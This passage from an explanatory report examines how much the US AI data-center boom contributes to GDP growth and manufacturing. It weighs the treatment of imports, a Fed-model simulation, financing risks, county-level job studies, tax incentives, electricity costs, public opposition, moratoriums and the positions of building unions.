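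The example also works in reverse. If Buck's 25% is the share after subtracting imports, the share before subtracting them would be about 70%. The investment research firm Evercore ISI calculated that same figure for the first half of 2025 without subtracting imports, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026). So 25% is too low to be a typical figure for that period before subtracting imports, which is some reason to think Buck's number allows for them.

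### Nvidia's own income

A reasonable objection to this arithmetic, and one that helps Nvidia's case, is that much of the price of an imported rack is Nvidia's own margin. Subtracting the full price as an import therefore removes some American income along with the value of the foreign work. The national accounts should add that income back as an export, because Nvidia supplies designs to factories overseas, but Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy warn that official statistics may not record all of it.

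Racks make up about 84% of the cost of the computing systems in Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, so about $51 billion of the imports in the example would be racks. If Nvidia kept three quarters of that, American income would be about $38 billion higher, and the boom's contribution would rise from 9% to nearly 19%. These figures are an upper limit because they assume that Nvidia supplies every rack, receives the full price and books all the profit in the United States.

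Even at the upper limit, the extra income goes to Nvidia's engineers, its shareholders and the tax authorities. It would strengthen Buck's claim about growth but add little support to the claim about manufacturing.

Another objection is that the overall trade deficit has hardly changed. The New York Fed economist di Giovanni concludes in *Has the AI Boom Impacted the U.S. Current Account?* (2026) that the boom has not substantially affected the trade balance, even though imports of semiconductors and servers have climbed. Furman also finds that the total deficit is roughly flat, with the AI part growing and the rest shrinking.

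How much to subtract for imported servers depends on why other imports fell. If tariffs or weak demand reduced them, the deficit would have fallen without the boom, and subtracting the servers in full is correct. If the boom displaced other imports, subtracting the servers in full is too much. Past booms suggest that this kind of investment widens the deficit. Using data from 1993 to 2019, Fiori and colleagues found that a typical advance in the technology of capital goods raised the deficit by about 0.2% of GDP for several quarters.

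### Why estimates range from a fifth to nine tenths

Economists have published very different figures for AI's share of growth, mostly because they use different definitions. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the national accounts, write that the accounts have no line for AI. Economists therefore have to choose which official categories to count.

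The highest well-known figure is from Jason Furman, who calculated in 2025 that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of that year, before subtracting imports. The World Economic Forum's *How data centres and AI are becoming a new engine of growth* (2025) gives a similar figure, attributing 80% of the rise in final private domestic demand to data centers and related high-tech spending. This demand includes everything American households and businesses buy, even foreign goods. The article also acknowledges that most of the hardware comes from abroad, so its 80% figure is consistent with a much lower share of GDP growth.

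The Trump administration's figure also seems to be gross. According to AI News (2026), the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) estimates that AI investment raised GDP by 1.3% in the first half of 2025. This makes more sense as an annual rate than as a six-month increase, because the whole economy grew by only about 0.8% in those six months. Growth averaged 1.6% at an annual rate over the two quarters, so 1.3 points would be about 80% of it, the same as the World Economic Forum's share.

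Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that technology investment contributed more than one percentage point to US growth in the first quarter of 2025 before subtracting imports, and almost 0.3 points after. Net of imports, it contributed 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They put the average contribution over the three quarters at around 20% of GDP growth.

Their quarterly numbers give a slightly lower share of 15%, since the three contributions add up to 1.1 points and the three growth rates (−0.6%, 3.8% and 4.3%) add up to 7.5. Rounding can't explain all of the difference. The share depends even more on which quarters are counted. The first two alone give 28%, because the economy shrank in the first, which made their combined growth small. Consumer spending added 1.7 points in the second quarter and 2.4 in the third, far more than technology did.

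A share of growth is an unstable measure because when the economy barely grows, almost any expanding industry can account for all of the growth or more. In a March 2026 draft of his financing paper, Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that AI infrastructure accounted for essentially all growth in the fourth quarter of 2025. Growth was weak that quarter, so the high share reflects weakness in the rest of the economy as much as data center investment.

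Estimates also differ in how much software they include. Carpinelli and her coauthors include all of it, and American businesses invest about three times as much in software as in computer hardware. Most software is produced domestically, so including it raises the contribution to growth after subtracting imports. But it also brings in payroll programs and video games, which have little to do with AI data centers.

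Carpinelli and colleagues also added up what technology industries produce, instead of what their customers buy. By this measure, the industries contributed 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points in the first two quarters, respectively, or about 40% of growth. The measure covers computer manufacturing, data processing and computer systems design, so it includes services that companies sell from data centers finished years ago.

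| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Imports subtracted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, in 2025 | Information processing equipment and software | First half of 2025 | No | 92% of growth |
| World Economic Forum | Data centers and related high-tech spending | First half of 2025 | No | 80% of the rise in private demand |
| Carpinelli and colleagues, by production | Output of technology industries | First half of 2025 | Not needed | About 40% of growth |
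| PIMCO | AI-related activity | 2025 | Yes | About 0.5 points, or a quarter of growth |
| Carpinelli and colleagues, by spending | Computer equipment and software | First nine months of 2025 | Yes | About 20% of growth |

The estimates are much closer when they treat imports the same way. Buck's 25% falls within the lower group and is a defensible description of where growth showed up in 2025, but it does not measure how much growth the data centers caused.

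### What would have happened without the data centers

A category's contribution to growth measures only how much of total growth falls in that category. If the category disappeared, some of its workers and money would go into other projects. Fortune (2025) reported that Furman made this point about his own 92% figure, saying that some of that growth would still have happened without the investment.

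Economists need a model of the whole economy to estimate the effect of removing data center investment. In November 2026 Furman published a simulation using FRB/US, the model that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996. The model has 284 equations for households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets, and researchers estimated about 60 of them from decades of data.

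Furman compared the actual economy with one in which data center investment had stayed on its earlier trend. The extra investment in computers, communications equipment and data center construction began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that 75% of it came from abroad, with close to 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and about 10% for construction. That share is higher than the 64% in the example above because equipment makes up more of the spending he counts.

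Two other assumptions affect the result. In the model, the Fed raises interest rates gradually when inflation or output is too high. The model also assumes that people form their expectations from past patterns in the data, so they don't spend more today in anticipation of what AI will be able to do.

By the third quarter of 2026, the buildout alone had raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. The GDP effect was about 0.6% including the accompanying rise in share prices, which makes shareholders feel richer and spend more, much of it on American goods and services. Furman attributes about 40% of the gain in US share values since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 to seven firms.

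The 0.3% is almost the same as the domestic part of the spending, which is a quarter of 1.3%. The total would be bigger in a simple input-output model, because workers and suppliers spend what they earn. In Furman's simulation, higher interest rates seem to cancel most of that extra spending.

The 0.3% effect built up over two and a quarter years, so it works out to a little over 0.1 percentage points a year. If the economy grows at about 2% a year, that is 6% or 7% of growth, or about 13% with the stock market included. The higher figure is roughly half of Buck's, but the comparison is loose because Furman's period runs into 2026 and he leaves out software.

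S&P Global used a wider definition, which included software, research and development, and power construction, and got a larger effect. It estimated that GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about half a percent larger than it would have been if spending on data centers and related technology had followed its 2011–2022 trend. Furman's 0.3% is for a date more than a year later, after spending had risen a lot, so the gap between the two estimates would probably be larger if they covered the same quarter.

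Furman also used the simulation to project the effect through 2028. If extra data center spending reaches 1.6% of GDP at the end of 2026 and stays there, GDP would be about 0.45% higher by the end of 2028 than without it. If spending keeps growing by another 0.5% of GDP each year, the effect would reach about 0.7%. Even the larger effect would be modest for what Furman calls one of the largest peacetime investment expansions in American history.

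Furman calls the simulation "just one model, not the definitive truth." The import share is probably the assumption that matters most. He thinks the true share could be higher than 75%, which would make the effect smaller, while the objection about Nvidia's design income implies a lower share and a larger effect. If the import share were 64%, the domestic part of the spending would be nearly 0.5% of GDP instead of 0.3%. At 90%, it would be little more than 0.1%.

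### What the simulation leaves out

Furman excludes any productivity gains, whether from companies using AI or from the new equipment itself. This is the most important omission, since companies build data centers to sell what the centers produce. He thinks a small gain is beginning to appear but calls the signs debatable.

In a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo and colleagues similarly find small effects on productivity so far and think the recent pickup mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI. They still expect large and lasting effects in the long run, because AI is spreading and improving quickly and leading to other inventions. Past investment booms give some support for this. Fiori and colleagues estimate that a typical advance in capital goods historically raised output by about half a percentage point as businesses put the new equipment to use.

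Data centers can also add to GDP by selling their services. Carpinelli and colleagues think this could soon contribute about as much as the investment has. They estimate a rack with 72 GPUs costs about $4.5 million to deploy, including its share of the building. Cloud companies quote $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year to rent one, and running it costs around $0.2 million. At those prices the rack would pay for itself in five to nine months, though Carpinelli and colleagues use a more cautious figure of about a year.

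The conclusion Carpinelli and her coauthors reach depends on who buys the service. A household's chatbot subscription counts as consumption and adds directly to GDP. A foreign company's use of an American data center also adds directly, as an export. But if a car factory rents the same computing capacity, the rent is a cost of making cars, and GDP rises only if the factory produces more or better cars. They assume final users buy a large share, and they say nobody has data on the split.

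The prices are uncertain as well, because large customers negotiate contracts instead of paying the quoted rate. A data center also earns nothing from racks it can't rent. But revenue at the three largest public clouds was growing by more than 20% a year, and totaled around $350 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Much of it came from ordinary computing, and the companies don't report AI revenue separately.

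This is probably the best argument for expecting AI to matter more for growth than Furman's 0.3% suggests. But Buck's argument was about the investment, and the income from services would come to the United States even if every rack were made in Taiwan.

### Prices, interest rates and other investment

When demand rises faster than factories can expand, some of the extra spending goes into higher prices. Memory chips and software have both become more expensive, though new AI features may account for part of software's increase. Carollo and colleagues judge these price increases large enough to raise headline inflation, the rate for all consumer goods and services.

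Computers became cheaper almost every year in earlier decades, but Fiori and colleagues show that import prices for computers and semiconductors stopped falling after the pandemic and have since started to rise. These products make up about 16% of American goods imports, so the increase affects many buyers unconnected to data centers. Official growth figures exclude the part of the extra spending that only reflects higher prices.

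In the weeks before GTC DC, Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee said that data center construction and AI investment were contributing to inflation, according to CBS News' *AI is fueling "disturbingly high" inflation, Chicago Fed president says* (2026). Fed vice chair Philip Jefferson gave a similar warning on November 19, according to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026). He said the timing and size of any productivity gains remained uncertain.

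The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) reports that in August, spending on data centers was pushing interest rates up, but weaker housing investment was offsetting this for the time being. To the extent that data centers use workers and savings that would otherwise have gone into houses, the boom adds less to total output than the amount of data center investment recorded in the national accounts.

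Other investment has been weak. Excluding data centers and their equipment, private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, according to Furman. Over the past year, spending on other nonresidential buildings, excluding power projects, fell 13% after adjusting for construction costs. Factory construction fell 22%, more than office or warehouse construction.

The 22% fall in factory construction counts against Buck's claim that AI is reindustrializing America. Some of the fall was probably inevitable, because the factory projects that the CHIPS Act had set off a few years earlier were finishing. Companies can also install new production lines in buildings they already have. But a fall this large is hard to reconcile with a general industrial revival.

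It isn't clear how much of this weakness the data centers caused. The World Economic Forum article argues instead that AI investment made up for weakness that borrowing costs and policy uncertainty had already created. Both views can be partly true. Tariffs and office vacancies would have discouraged some builders anyway, while the boom helped keep interest rates high for the rest. The argument that AI investment made up for weakness elsewhere is stronger when the economy has more slack, so it was weaker in 2026, when inflation was above the Fed's target and unemployment was low, than in early 2025.

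### If the spending stops

In Furman's simulation, if the data center boom ended and the related stock gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. That would hurt, but it would be "nothing resembling a recession."

Imports are one reason the damage would be limited. If American companies stopped buying racks, much of the lost production would be in Asia and Mexico. Fiori and colleagues find that past American technology booms had a stronger effect on Taiwan and South Korea than their total trade with the United States would suggest. Nvidia's plan to make more in Arizona and Texas would increase both what the United States gains from each dollar of investment and what it would lose in a bust.

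The model treats a bust as roughly a boom in reverse, but credit doesn't always work that way. A lender with large losses may stop lending to businesses that have nothing to do with AI, so it matters how companies pay for data centers.

Until recently the big technology companies paid for almost all their investment out of their profits. According to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, that changed in late 2025, when their capital spending began to exceed the cash from their operations and they raised over $100 billion of new debt. They have also signed leases worth hundreds of billions of dollars that won't appear on their balance sheets for years.

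Outside investors now own more of the data center buildings. In Van Nieuwerburgh's main example, Meta initially owned all of Hyperion, a data center project of about two gigawatts, then sold 80% of the equity. The investment is around $30 billion, which probably covers mostly the buildings and power, because he estimates that a complete two-gigawatt campus would cost about $82 billion.

Morgan Stanley expected outside capital to pay for more than half of the $2.9 trillion needed between 2025 and 2028. About 40% of the total would be debt, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft, and private credit funds would supply about 70% of that debt. These funds lend money from pension funds, insurers and other investors, and disclose less than banks do.

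A debt share of 40% understates the risk because the debt is spread unevenly. Technology companies mostly buy the computers with their own money, while outside lenders finance the buildings and power equipment, often lending 70% to 80% of their value. On the 200-megawatt campus, the building and power equipment cost $2.6 billion, so at 75% debt the lenders would put in $1.95 billion and the owners $0.65 billion. If the property lost a quarter of its value, the owners' stake would be worth nothing, and the lenders would bear any further loss.

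A data center's value depends on its tenant. Investors accept so much debt because Amazon, Microsoft and the other large renters have strong credit ratings. But the demand behind some of their leases comes from AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no public credit rating when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote his March draft. If several AI companies cut their orders at once, many buildings would lose value. The September version of his paper also lists the risks of delays in getting power, obsolete computers, and debts that are hard to see from outside. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that the new financing spreads these risks across more investors without reducing them.

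Economists disagree about how quickly the computers lose value. According to an analysis published by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, faster GPUs displace older ones every two or three years, and nobody yet knows what a used one is worth. Carpinelli and colleagues are less worried, because a rack that pays for itself in a year has recovered its cost before then, and its owner can still use it for easier work. Their argument is sound as long as rents stay high and the racks stay busy, but neither would be likely in a bust.

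A fall in share prices could do more immediate harm than bad loans. In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, Atlanta Fed economists Mitra and Rapach (2026) estimated how much consumption would fall if the S&P 500 dropped by 25%, 35% or 50%. They combined data on household share ownership with estimates of how much people spend out of each dollar of stock market wealth. For example, if a household cuts its spending by three cents for every dollar it loses, a $100,000 loss reduces its spending by $3,000. They project that national consumption would fall enough to affect the business cycle.

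An economist quoted by Fortune (2026) warned that a loss of confidence in AI would lower share prices and investment at the same time. Consumers would probably spend less just as technology companies cancelled orders. The Fed could lower interest rates to limit the damage, but it would have less freedom to do so if inflation were still above its target.

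## What happens to jobs and costs where data centers are built

Economists can study the local effect of data centers more directly than the national one, because some counties have data centers and others don't. Most of the studies find more jobs in host counties, though one team has sharply cut its main estimate. The studies also find higher home prices and, less certainly, higher electricity prices.

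The main difficulty in measuring a data center's effect on local jobs is that companies choose where to build. They look for high-voltage power, fiber and suitable land, often in places that are already growing. One study found that private employment grew 13.6% between 2003 and 2007 in counties that later got data centers, compared with 7.8% in other counties. A before-and-after comparison would therefore count growth that was probably coming anyway as an effect of the data center.

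### Bahar and Wright's first results

That study is *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, by the economists Bahar and Wright (2026). They worked out opening dates for about 770 American facilities, mostly from the edit history of OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained online map. From these dates they identified 93 counties that got their first large data center between 2008 and 2024.

They used a technique called synthetic control. For each host county, a computer looks for a weighted mix of counties without a large data center whose employment followed the same path in the years before the opening. The mix then stands in for what would have happened without the data center:

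effect = Y − (w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + w₃Y₃ + …)

Y is employment in the host county, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are employment in the comparison counties. The weights w can't be negative and must add up to one. Suppose the best match is 50% county A, 30% county B and 20% county C. Over the next six years, employment grows by 6% in A, 8% in B and 10.5% in C, so the weighted mix grows by 7.5%. If employment in the host county grows by 12%, it ends up about 4.2% higher than the method predicts.

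In May 2026, Bahar and Wright estimated that a county's first data center raised total private employment by 4.2% after six years. Other methods gave about 5%. Employment rose by 11% in construction and 22% in the information sector, which includes software, telecommunications and data processing. A standard regression that didn't match similar counties put the total at 15%, so most of that apparent gain came from differences between counties that attract data centers and those that don't.

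The information-sector gain appeared only in counties where cloud and AI companies such as Amazon and Google ran their own sites. Those counties gained 43%, or about 290 jobs in a typical county. Counties with only colocation facilities, whose owners rent space to other companies, had no gain. Bahar and Wright attribute this to the big operators hiring fiber contractors and network specialists nearby, while companies that rent space can run their machines from another city.

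The estimate for total employment is harder to believe. It implied about 4,400 extra jobs in the median host county, but a large campus typically employs only 50 to 200 people. Many counties had more than one facility, which would help explain the large estimate, but counties with a single facility had the bigger percentage gain, 5.8% compared with 2.5%. Some of those counties may be so small that a few hundred jobs are a large percentage increase, but the pattern also suggests that the method was still counting unrelated growth.

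### The August revision

Bahar and Wright published new results in August in Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*. They roughly doubled the number of facilities studied and compared host counties with places where a company had announced a data center and then canceled it, rather than with weighted mixes of counties. The canceled sites had presumably met the same requirements for power, land and fiber, so these places should resemble host counties more closely.

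| | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | About 770 | About 1,500, plus 52 canceled projects |
| Total private employment | Up 4–5%, or about 4,400 jobs in the median county | No estimate |
| Technology employment | Information sector up 22%, or about 500 jobs | Data processing up 56% and telecommunications up 43% |
| Jobs in a typical county | See above | 100–200 |
| Wages | Up about 3% | Unchanged |
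| Home prices | Up 2%, not statistically significant | Up 2–5% |

The 56% gain applies to a much smaller industry than the earlier 22% does. Data processing made up only 14% of information-sector employment in the median host county. In a May note, *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* (2026), Bahar and Wright attributed the growth in data processing to the operator's own staff. Much of the August gain is therefore probably jobs in the data center itself. Only the sites of cloud and AI companies brought extra telecommunications jobs.

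The new comparison has weaknesses too. It relies on a small group of 52 canceled projects, and companies may have canceled some of them because the local economy was weakening. That would make the finished data centers look better for local economies than they are.

Still, 100 to 200 jobs is in line with what some local officials expect. Straight Arrow's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact* reports that the mayor of De Soto, Kansas, a town of 7,000, expects 150 to 200 jobs from planned data centers. The August estimate is more believable than the May one, but it leaves out most of the electricians, restaurant workers and others whom the May estimate tried to count.

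### Alvarez and colleagues' shift-share study

Alvarez and colleagues dealt with the choice of location differently. Their method, called a shift-share design, predicts how much each county's data center industry should have grown, using only information that recent local growth could not have influenced. The "share" is an old feature of the county, and the "shift" is a later change somewhere else:

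predicted growth = the county's old exposure × data center growth abroad

In the May 2026 version, the economists predicted each county's data center growth using two measures of exposure. One was the county's distance to a long-distance fiber connection, which they combined with the growth of data center revenue in China. The other was the county's 1980 share of the nation's urban college population, which they combined with revenue growth in the rest of the world. A boom in an Ohio county can't have caused Chinese companies to build data centers, so if counties with more predicted growth also gained more jobs, data centers are a likely reason.

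The table gives the effects from 1995 to 2020 of multiplying a county's cumulative data center revenue by about 2.7, a one-unit increase in its natural logarithm. The last column compares counties only with others in the same state.

| Outcome | All counties | Within the same state |
|---|---|---|
| Total employment | +3.9% | +2.6%, not significant |
| Data-processing employment | +29% | +25% |
| Construction employment | +7.1% | +0.3%, not significant |
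| Total wages on tax returns | +5.9% | +5.6% |
| House prices, relative to 1995 | +17.7% | +13.6% |
| Electricity price | +0.9% | +0.1%, not significant |

The wage figure is the total for the county. The number of tax returns also rose by 5.9%, so wages per return hardly changed. More people were earning money in these counties, but the average earner wasn't clearly better off. That fits Bahar and Wright's August finding on wages.

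The evidence on total employment and electricity prices is weaker than it appears in the first column, because neither effect is statistically significant when counties are compared within the same state. That comparison may miss an effect on electricity prices. Utilities often charge the same rates across much of a state, so a data center could raise bills by the same amount in its own county and in the comparison county.

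The 1980 college population is also a questionable choice. Counties with many graduates in 1980 had other reasons to prosper after 1995, including universities and software companies. Alvarez and colleagues have since replaced both measures with one based on terrain where long-distance routes were cheap to build and another based on access points to the fiber network. The new measures are more credible because they don't systematically predict how counties were doing before the data center expansion. The revised study still finds gains in total employment and wages, along with lasting increases in house prices. It also finds that electricity prices rise, but only later.

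### Cities gain more than rural counties

The effect of data centers on employment varies widely by place. Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, compared counties before and after their first data center with similar counties that had none. Employment rose by an average of 0.9% in the first three years and by about 3.5% in the longer term. The gain was 4.1% in metropolitan counties and negligible in less populous ones.

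Their explanation is that a city already has contractors, equipment suppliers and skilled workers, while a rural county has to bring in many of them, and they take much of their pay home. But big cloud and AI companies often prefer rural or small-town sites, where land is cheap. In Bahar and Wright's May sample, the median county with only these companies' facilities had 36,000 private-sector jobs, compared with 366,000 in the median colocation county.

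Yue and Zeng found that wages rose by about 5%, which conflicts with Bahar and Wright's August results. Yue and Zeng's comparison may be more vulnerable to companies choosing growing places, as Alvarez and colleagues point out. An earlier finding conflicts in the other direction. The economist Michael Hicks found no measurable effect on total employment in Texas, according to Bahar and Wright's review of earlier work.

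### Factory jobs in other states

None of these studies can test Nvidia's claim about 300,000 manufacturing jobs, because the factories usually aren't in the same place as the data centers. For example, Crusoe makes electrical equipment in Tulsa. If a data center in rural Ohio orders switchgear from Tulsa, a county comparison doesn't count the Oklahoma factory jobs as a benefit of the data center. If Tulsa's county were in the comparison group, the extra jobs there would make the Ohio project look worse.

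Local gains can be small even when the national supply chain is large, so the local studies don't refute the input-output estimates. But they are a reason not to use those estimates to predict what a particular county will gain.

The studies also can't give a national total of net new jobs. Bahar and Wright found in May that counties next to a host county did not lose jobs, and that employment across the wider commuting area rose 1.7%. That suggests the host county wasn't simply taking jobs from its neighbors, though it could still be drawing workers and investment from farther away.

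The evidence is also limited by its age. Alvarez and colleagues' May estimates end in 2020, and Bahar and Wright's data end in 2024. Bahar and Wright put the cost of a typical large campus at $500 million to $2 billion, while the 200-megawatt AI campus Van Nieuwerburgh describes costs $8.2 billion. Most of the extra money goes to computers rather than people, so the number of jobs probably hasn't risen in proportion. A gigawatt campus in a small county could still have good or bad effects that nobody has measured yet. Bahar and Wright's May sample also excluded Northern Virginia, which had almost a quarter of the facilities in their source.

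### The drop in work after construction

Construction provides the most local work, but much of it is temporary. According to a magazine excerpt from Bahar and Wright, more than 1,300 people worked at Meta's campus in Papillion, Nebraska, at the peak of construction, and the campus has created just over 300 permanent operations jobs.

How sharply employment falls depends on whether the company keeps building. Alvarez and colleagues estimated in May that the effect on construction employment was many times larger in the decade to 2005 than over the full period to 2020. Bahar and Wright found instead that construction employment was still rising six years after the first opening, because companies often add buildings in phases and other companies follow. An electrician may have steady work for a decade in a growing cluster, but the work lasts a couple of years in a county that gets one building.

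### Tax exemptions

States have competed for these projects by giving up tax revenue. At least 35 offer tax incentives specifically for data centers, and packages for one facility often exceed $100 million, according to Bahar and Wright's May paper. A $100 million package would cost $500,000 per job if it brought 200 jobs, or $1 million per job if it brought 100. These figures overstate the cost per job because the job estimate leaves out construction workers and many suppliers, but they are still large.

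Brookings reports that Virginia's sales-tax exemption cost an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025. That is about $22,000 in one year for each of the nearly 74,000 jobs that the legislature's research commission attributes to the industry. In Texas, the projected cost is nearly $3.3 billion, according to an estimate by the watchdog group Good Jobs First cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

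Sales-tax exemptions cost states so much because AI computers are expensive. Van Nieuwerburgh's campus contains $5.6 billion of computing systems, and Texas's 6.25% state sales tax on them would be $350 million. The owner will replace the computers long before the building wears out, and the state can lose the revenue again each time.

These incentives make a difference only if the company would not have come without them. Bahar and Wright doubt that they often change the decisions of cloud and AI companies, for which incentives are only about 2% of construction investment. Power, land and fiber matter more. For colocation companies, incentives are 62% of investment and could well be decisive, but those facilities create the fewest jobs. A county can still gain overall if it collects property tax, since a large campus can become one of its biggest taxpayers.

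### Electricity, water and housing

Electricity is probably the cost residents notice most. Yue and Zeng found that retail electricity prices rose by about 5% after a data center opened, in places where the utility's territory was small enough to isolate the effect. They consider this estimate less certain than their others.

A local comparison can leave out the costs of a shared power grid, just as it leaves out distant factory jobs. In PJM, a grid region covering 65 million people in 13 states, power supply costs rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a single year, and data centers accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase. Their share was roughly $8 billion, or about $125 per resident, although businesses pay part of it. Many of those residents live hundreds of miles from the nearest data center and get none of its tax revenue. But data centers can't explain all of the national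 rise in residential rates, which was about 32% in the five years to July 2025.

In their revised study, Alvarez and colleagues also find lasting increases in how much water public systems withdraw. Some of that water presumably goes to cooling and some to new residents and businesses, so the increases don't directly measure data centers' own use.

Higher house prices benefit owners but hurt renters and first-time buyers. If wages stay the same while home prices rise by 2% to 5%, as Bahar and Wright now estimate, a local renter without a data center job could easily be worse off.

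Air pollution from powering data centers spreads beyond the places where they are built. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) estimates that generating their electricity causes about $25 billion in pollution and climate damage. Texas and Virginia account for 30% of that damage. Muller's preliminary comparison suggests that the damage from AI's energy use is small relative to AI's potential productivity gains. But the people who breathe the pollution may not share in those gains.

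### Public opinion

Most Americans now oppose having a data center nearby. In May 2026, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed a local AI data center, including 48% who were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). A Heatmap News survey put opposition at 75% in August (Moen, 2026, *In a big way, data centers are underwater with the public*). The lowest recent figure is 57%, from Rasmussen Reports in late November (*57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*).

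The Pew Research Center asked people about specific effects in January and again in July and August. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, gives these shares of adults who consider data centers "mostly bad":

| Mostly bad for | January | July–August | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | 12 |
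| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | 19 |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% | 9 |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | 9 |

Only about a quarter of people think data centers are bad for local jobs. Nvidia's argument about employment therefore addresses a concern that relatively few people have, and it doesn't address electricity bills.

Paying residents may not help much either. In October, President Trump suggested that companies pay residents a "dividend" to make data centers popular. Heatmap News asked 2,500 registered voters that month what one-time payment they would accept for a data center near them, and a majority said no amount would be enough (*Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them*, 2026). The median answer among the rest was around $10,000. When a developer offered $10,000 to residents of Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, some compared it to a bribe. Their reaction suggests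 the reluctance is genuine, though people may answer a survey differently from a real offer.

### Local bans and the moratorium bill

By the time of GTC DC, many places had turned opposition to data centers into policy. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026) puts the count at 45 of 46. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a large site, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it.

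Labor Notes reports that some 700 cities and counties have passed bans or area-wide pauses on data centers. In August, the law firm McGuireWoods counted just over 100 local governments with bans or restrictions (*State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*). The two counts probably use different definitions, but the number was clearly rising.

Five states have suspended approvals for new data centers and 14 more are considering it, according to Labor Notes. New York was the first. According to a North Dakota Legislature memo, New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium in June on state permits for data centers drawing more than 20 megawatts, a tenth the size of Van Nieuwerburgh's example. In July, Governor Kathy Hochul halted new permits by executive order until the state writes rules for the largest sites (Thibault 2026, *New York contractors decry state’s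 data center moratorium, the nation’s first*).

Maine's legislature passed a data center moratorium in the spring, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have stopped a $550 million project to turn a closed paper mill into a data center. She supported a pause in principle and signed a separate law denying data centers state tax incentives.

Texas may matter most to Nvidia, since Foxconn and Wistron assemble its computers there and many customers are building data centers in the state. Governor Greg Abbott welcomed data centers but halted approvals in August. He lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, who wants a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned US capacity. Lasting restrictions could reduce future job totals far more than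 any correction to the models would.

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would stop construction of all new large AI data centers nationwide until Congress passes laws on AI safety, worker protections and environmental standards. Because the bill addresses AI as well as the buildings, a developer couldn't satisfy it by paying for a new substation.

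### The building unions' defense

The unions whose members build data centers are among the strongest defenders of these projects. In September, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) and four other building unions joined OpenAI, SoftBank, Blackstone and its data center company QTS in a new group, the American Infrastructure Alliance. Nichols (2026) reports in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* that the group will campaign in seven states for standards that would make moratoriums unnecessary. The IBEW's president, Kenneth Cooper, said blanket bans would "threaten good middle-class jobs."

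Don Slaiman, an IBEW officer in the Washington area, where Nvidia plans its training pilot, argued in the *New York Times* that data centers are the best opportunity in generations for blue-collar workers. Slaiman wrote that if unions refuse the work, it will move to states where unions are weaker.

The companies gain political support from these alliances. Meta agreed in August to a training partnership with North America's Building Trades Unions, a federation of 14 trades. Hutchinson (2026) notes in *Meta partners with North America's Building Trades Unions* that community sentiment had soured by then. OpenAI and BlackRock have similar deals. Labor Notes reports that union officers encourage members to attend county hearings in their work clothes.

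Some union members are less enthusiastic. Labor Notes interviewed workers from nine union locals, and many worried about job conditions, utility bills and their unions' reputation. An apprentice in Columbus, Ohio, said that data centers made up 60% of her local's work, but that sites had almost no fully qualified electricians to train her. Training is one of the main long-term benefits that the unions and companies promise. Data centers are still a small share of union construction nationally, so the boom matters much more to some locals than to others.

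Unions outside construction are more hostile. National leaders of the nurses', flight attendants' and office workers' unions have called for limits, mostly because they expect employers to use AI for automation and surveillance. Stephen Lerner makes a similar appeal in Portside's *It’s Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026). Electricians and nurses can reasonably disagree about data centers, since electricians get work building them while nurses have to live with the AI they run.

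### A pause with negotiated terms

Bernstein and Bloom propose using a pause to negotiate a deal. They think the public is right to want one, but they want construction to resume on better terms, with three kinds of commitment:

- **Project labor agreements.** Before work starts, unions and developers would agree on pay, training and work rules that bind every contractor. In return, the unions would promise not to strike.
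- **Community benefits agreements.** Developers would fund roads, substations, water systems and schools, and offer nearby residents cheaper electricity and water. An independent local body would monitor the promises, and developers would pay penalties for breaking them.
- **More American equipment.** The government would extend chip-factory incentives to server assembly, and developers would gradually buy more from domestic suppliers.

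The third part is closest to Nvidia's own argument. Bernstein and Bloom estimate that materials for the buildings could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years, and chips and servers perhaps another $3 trillion. Even a modest shift toward American suppliers would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

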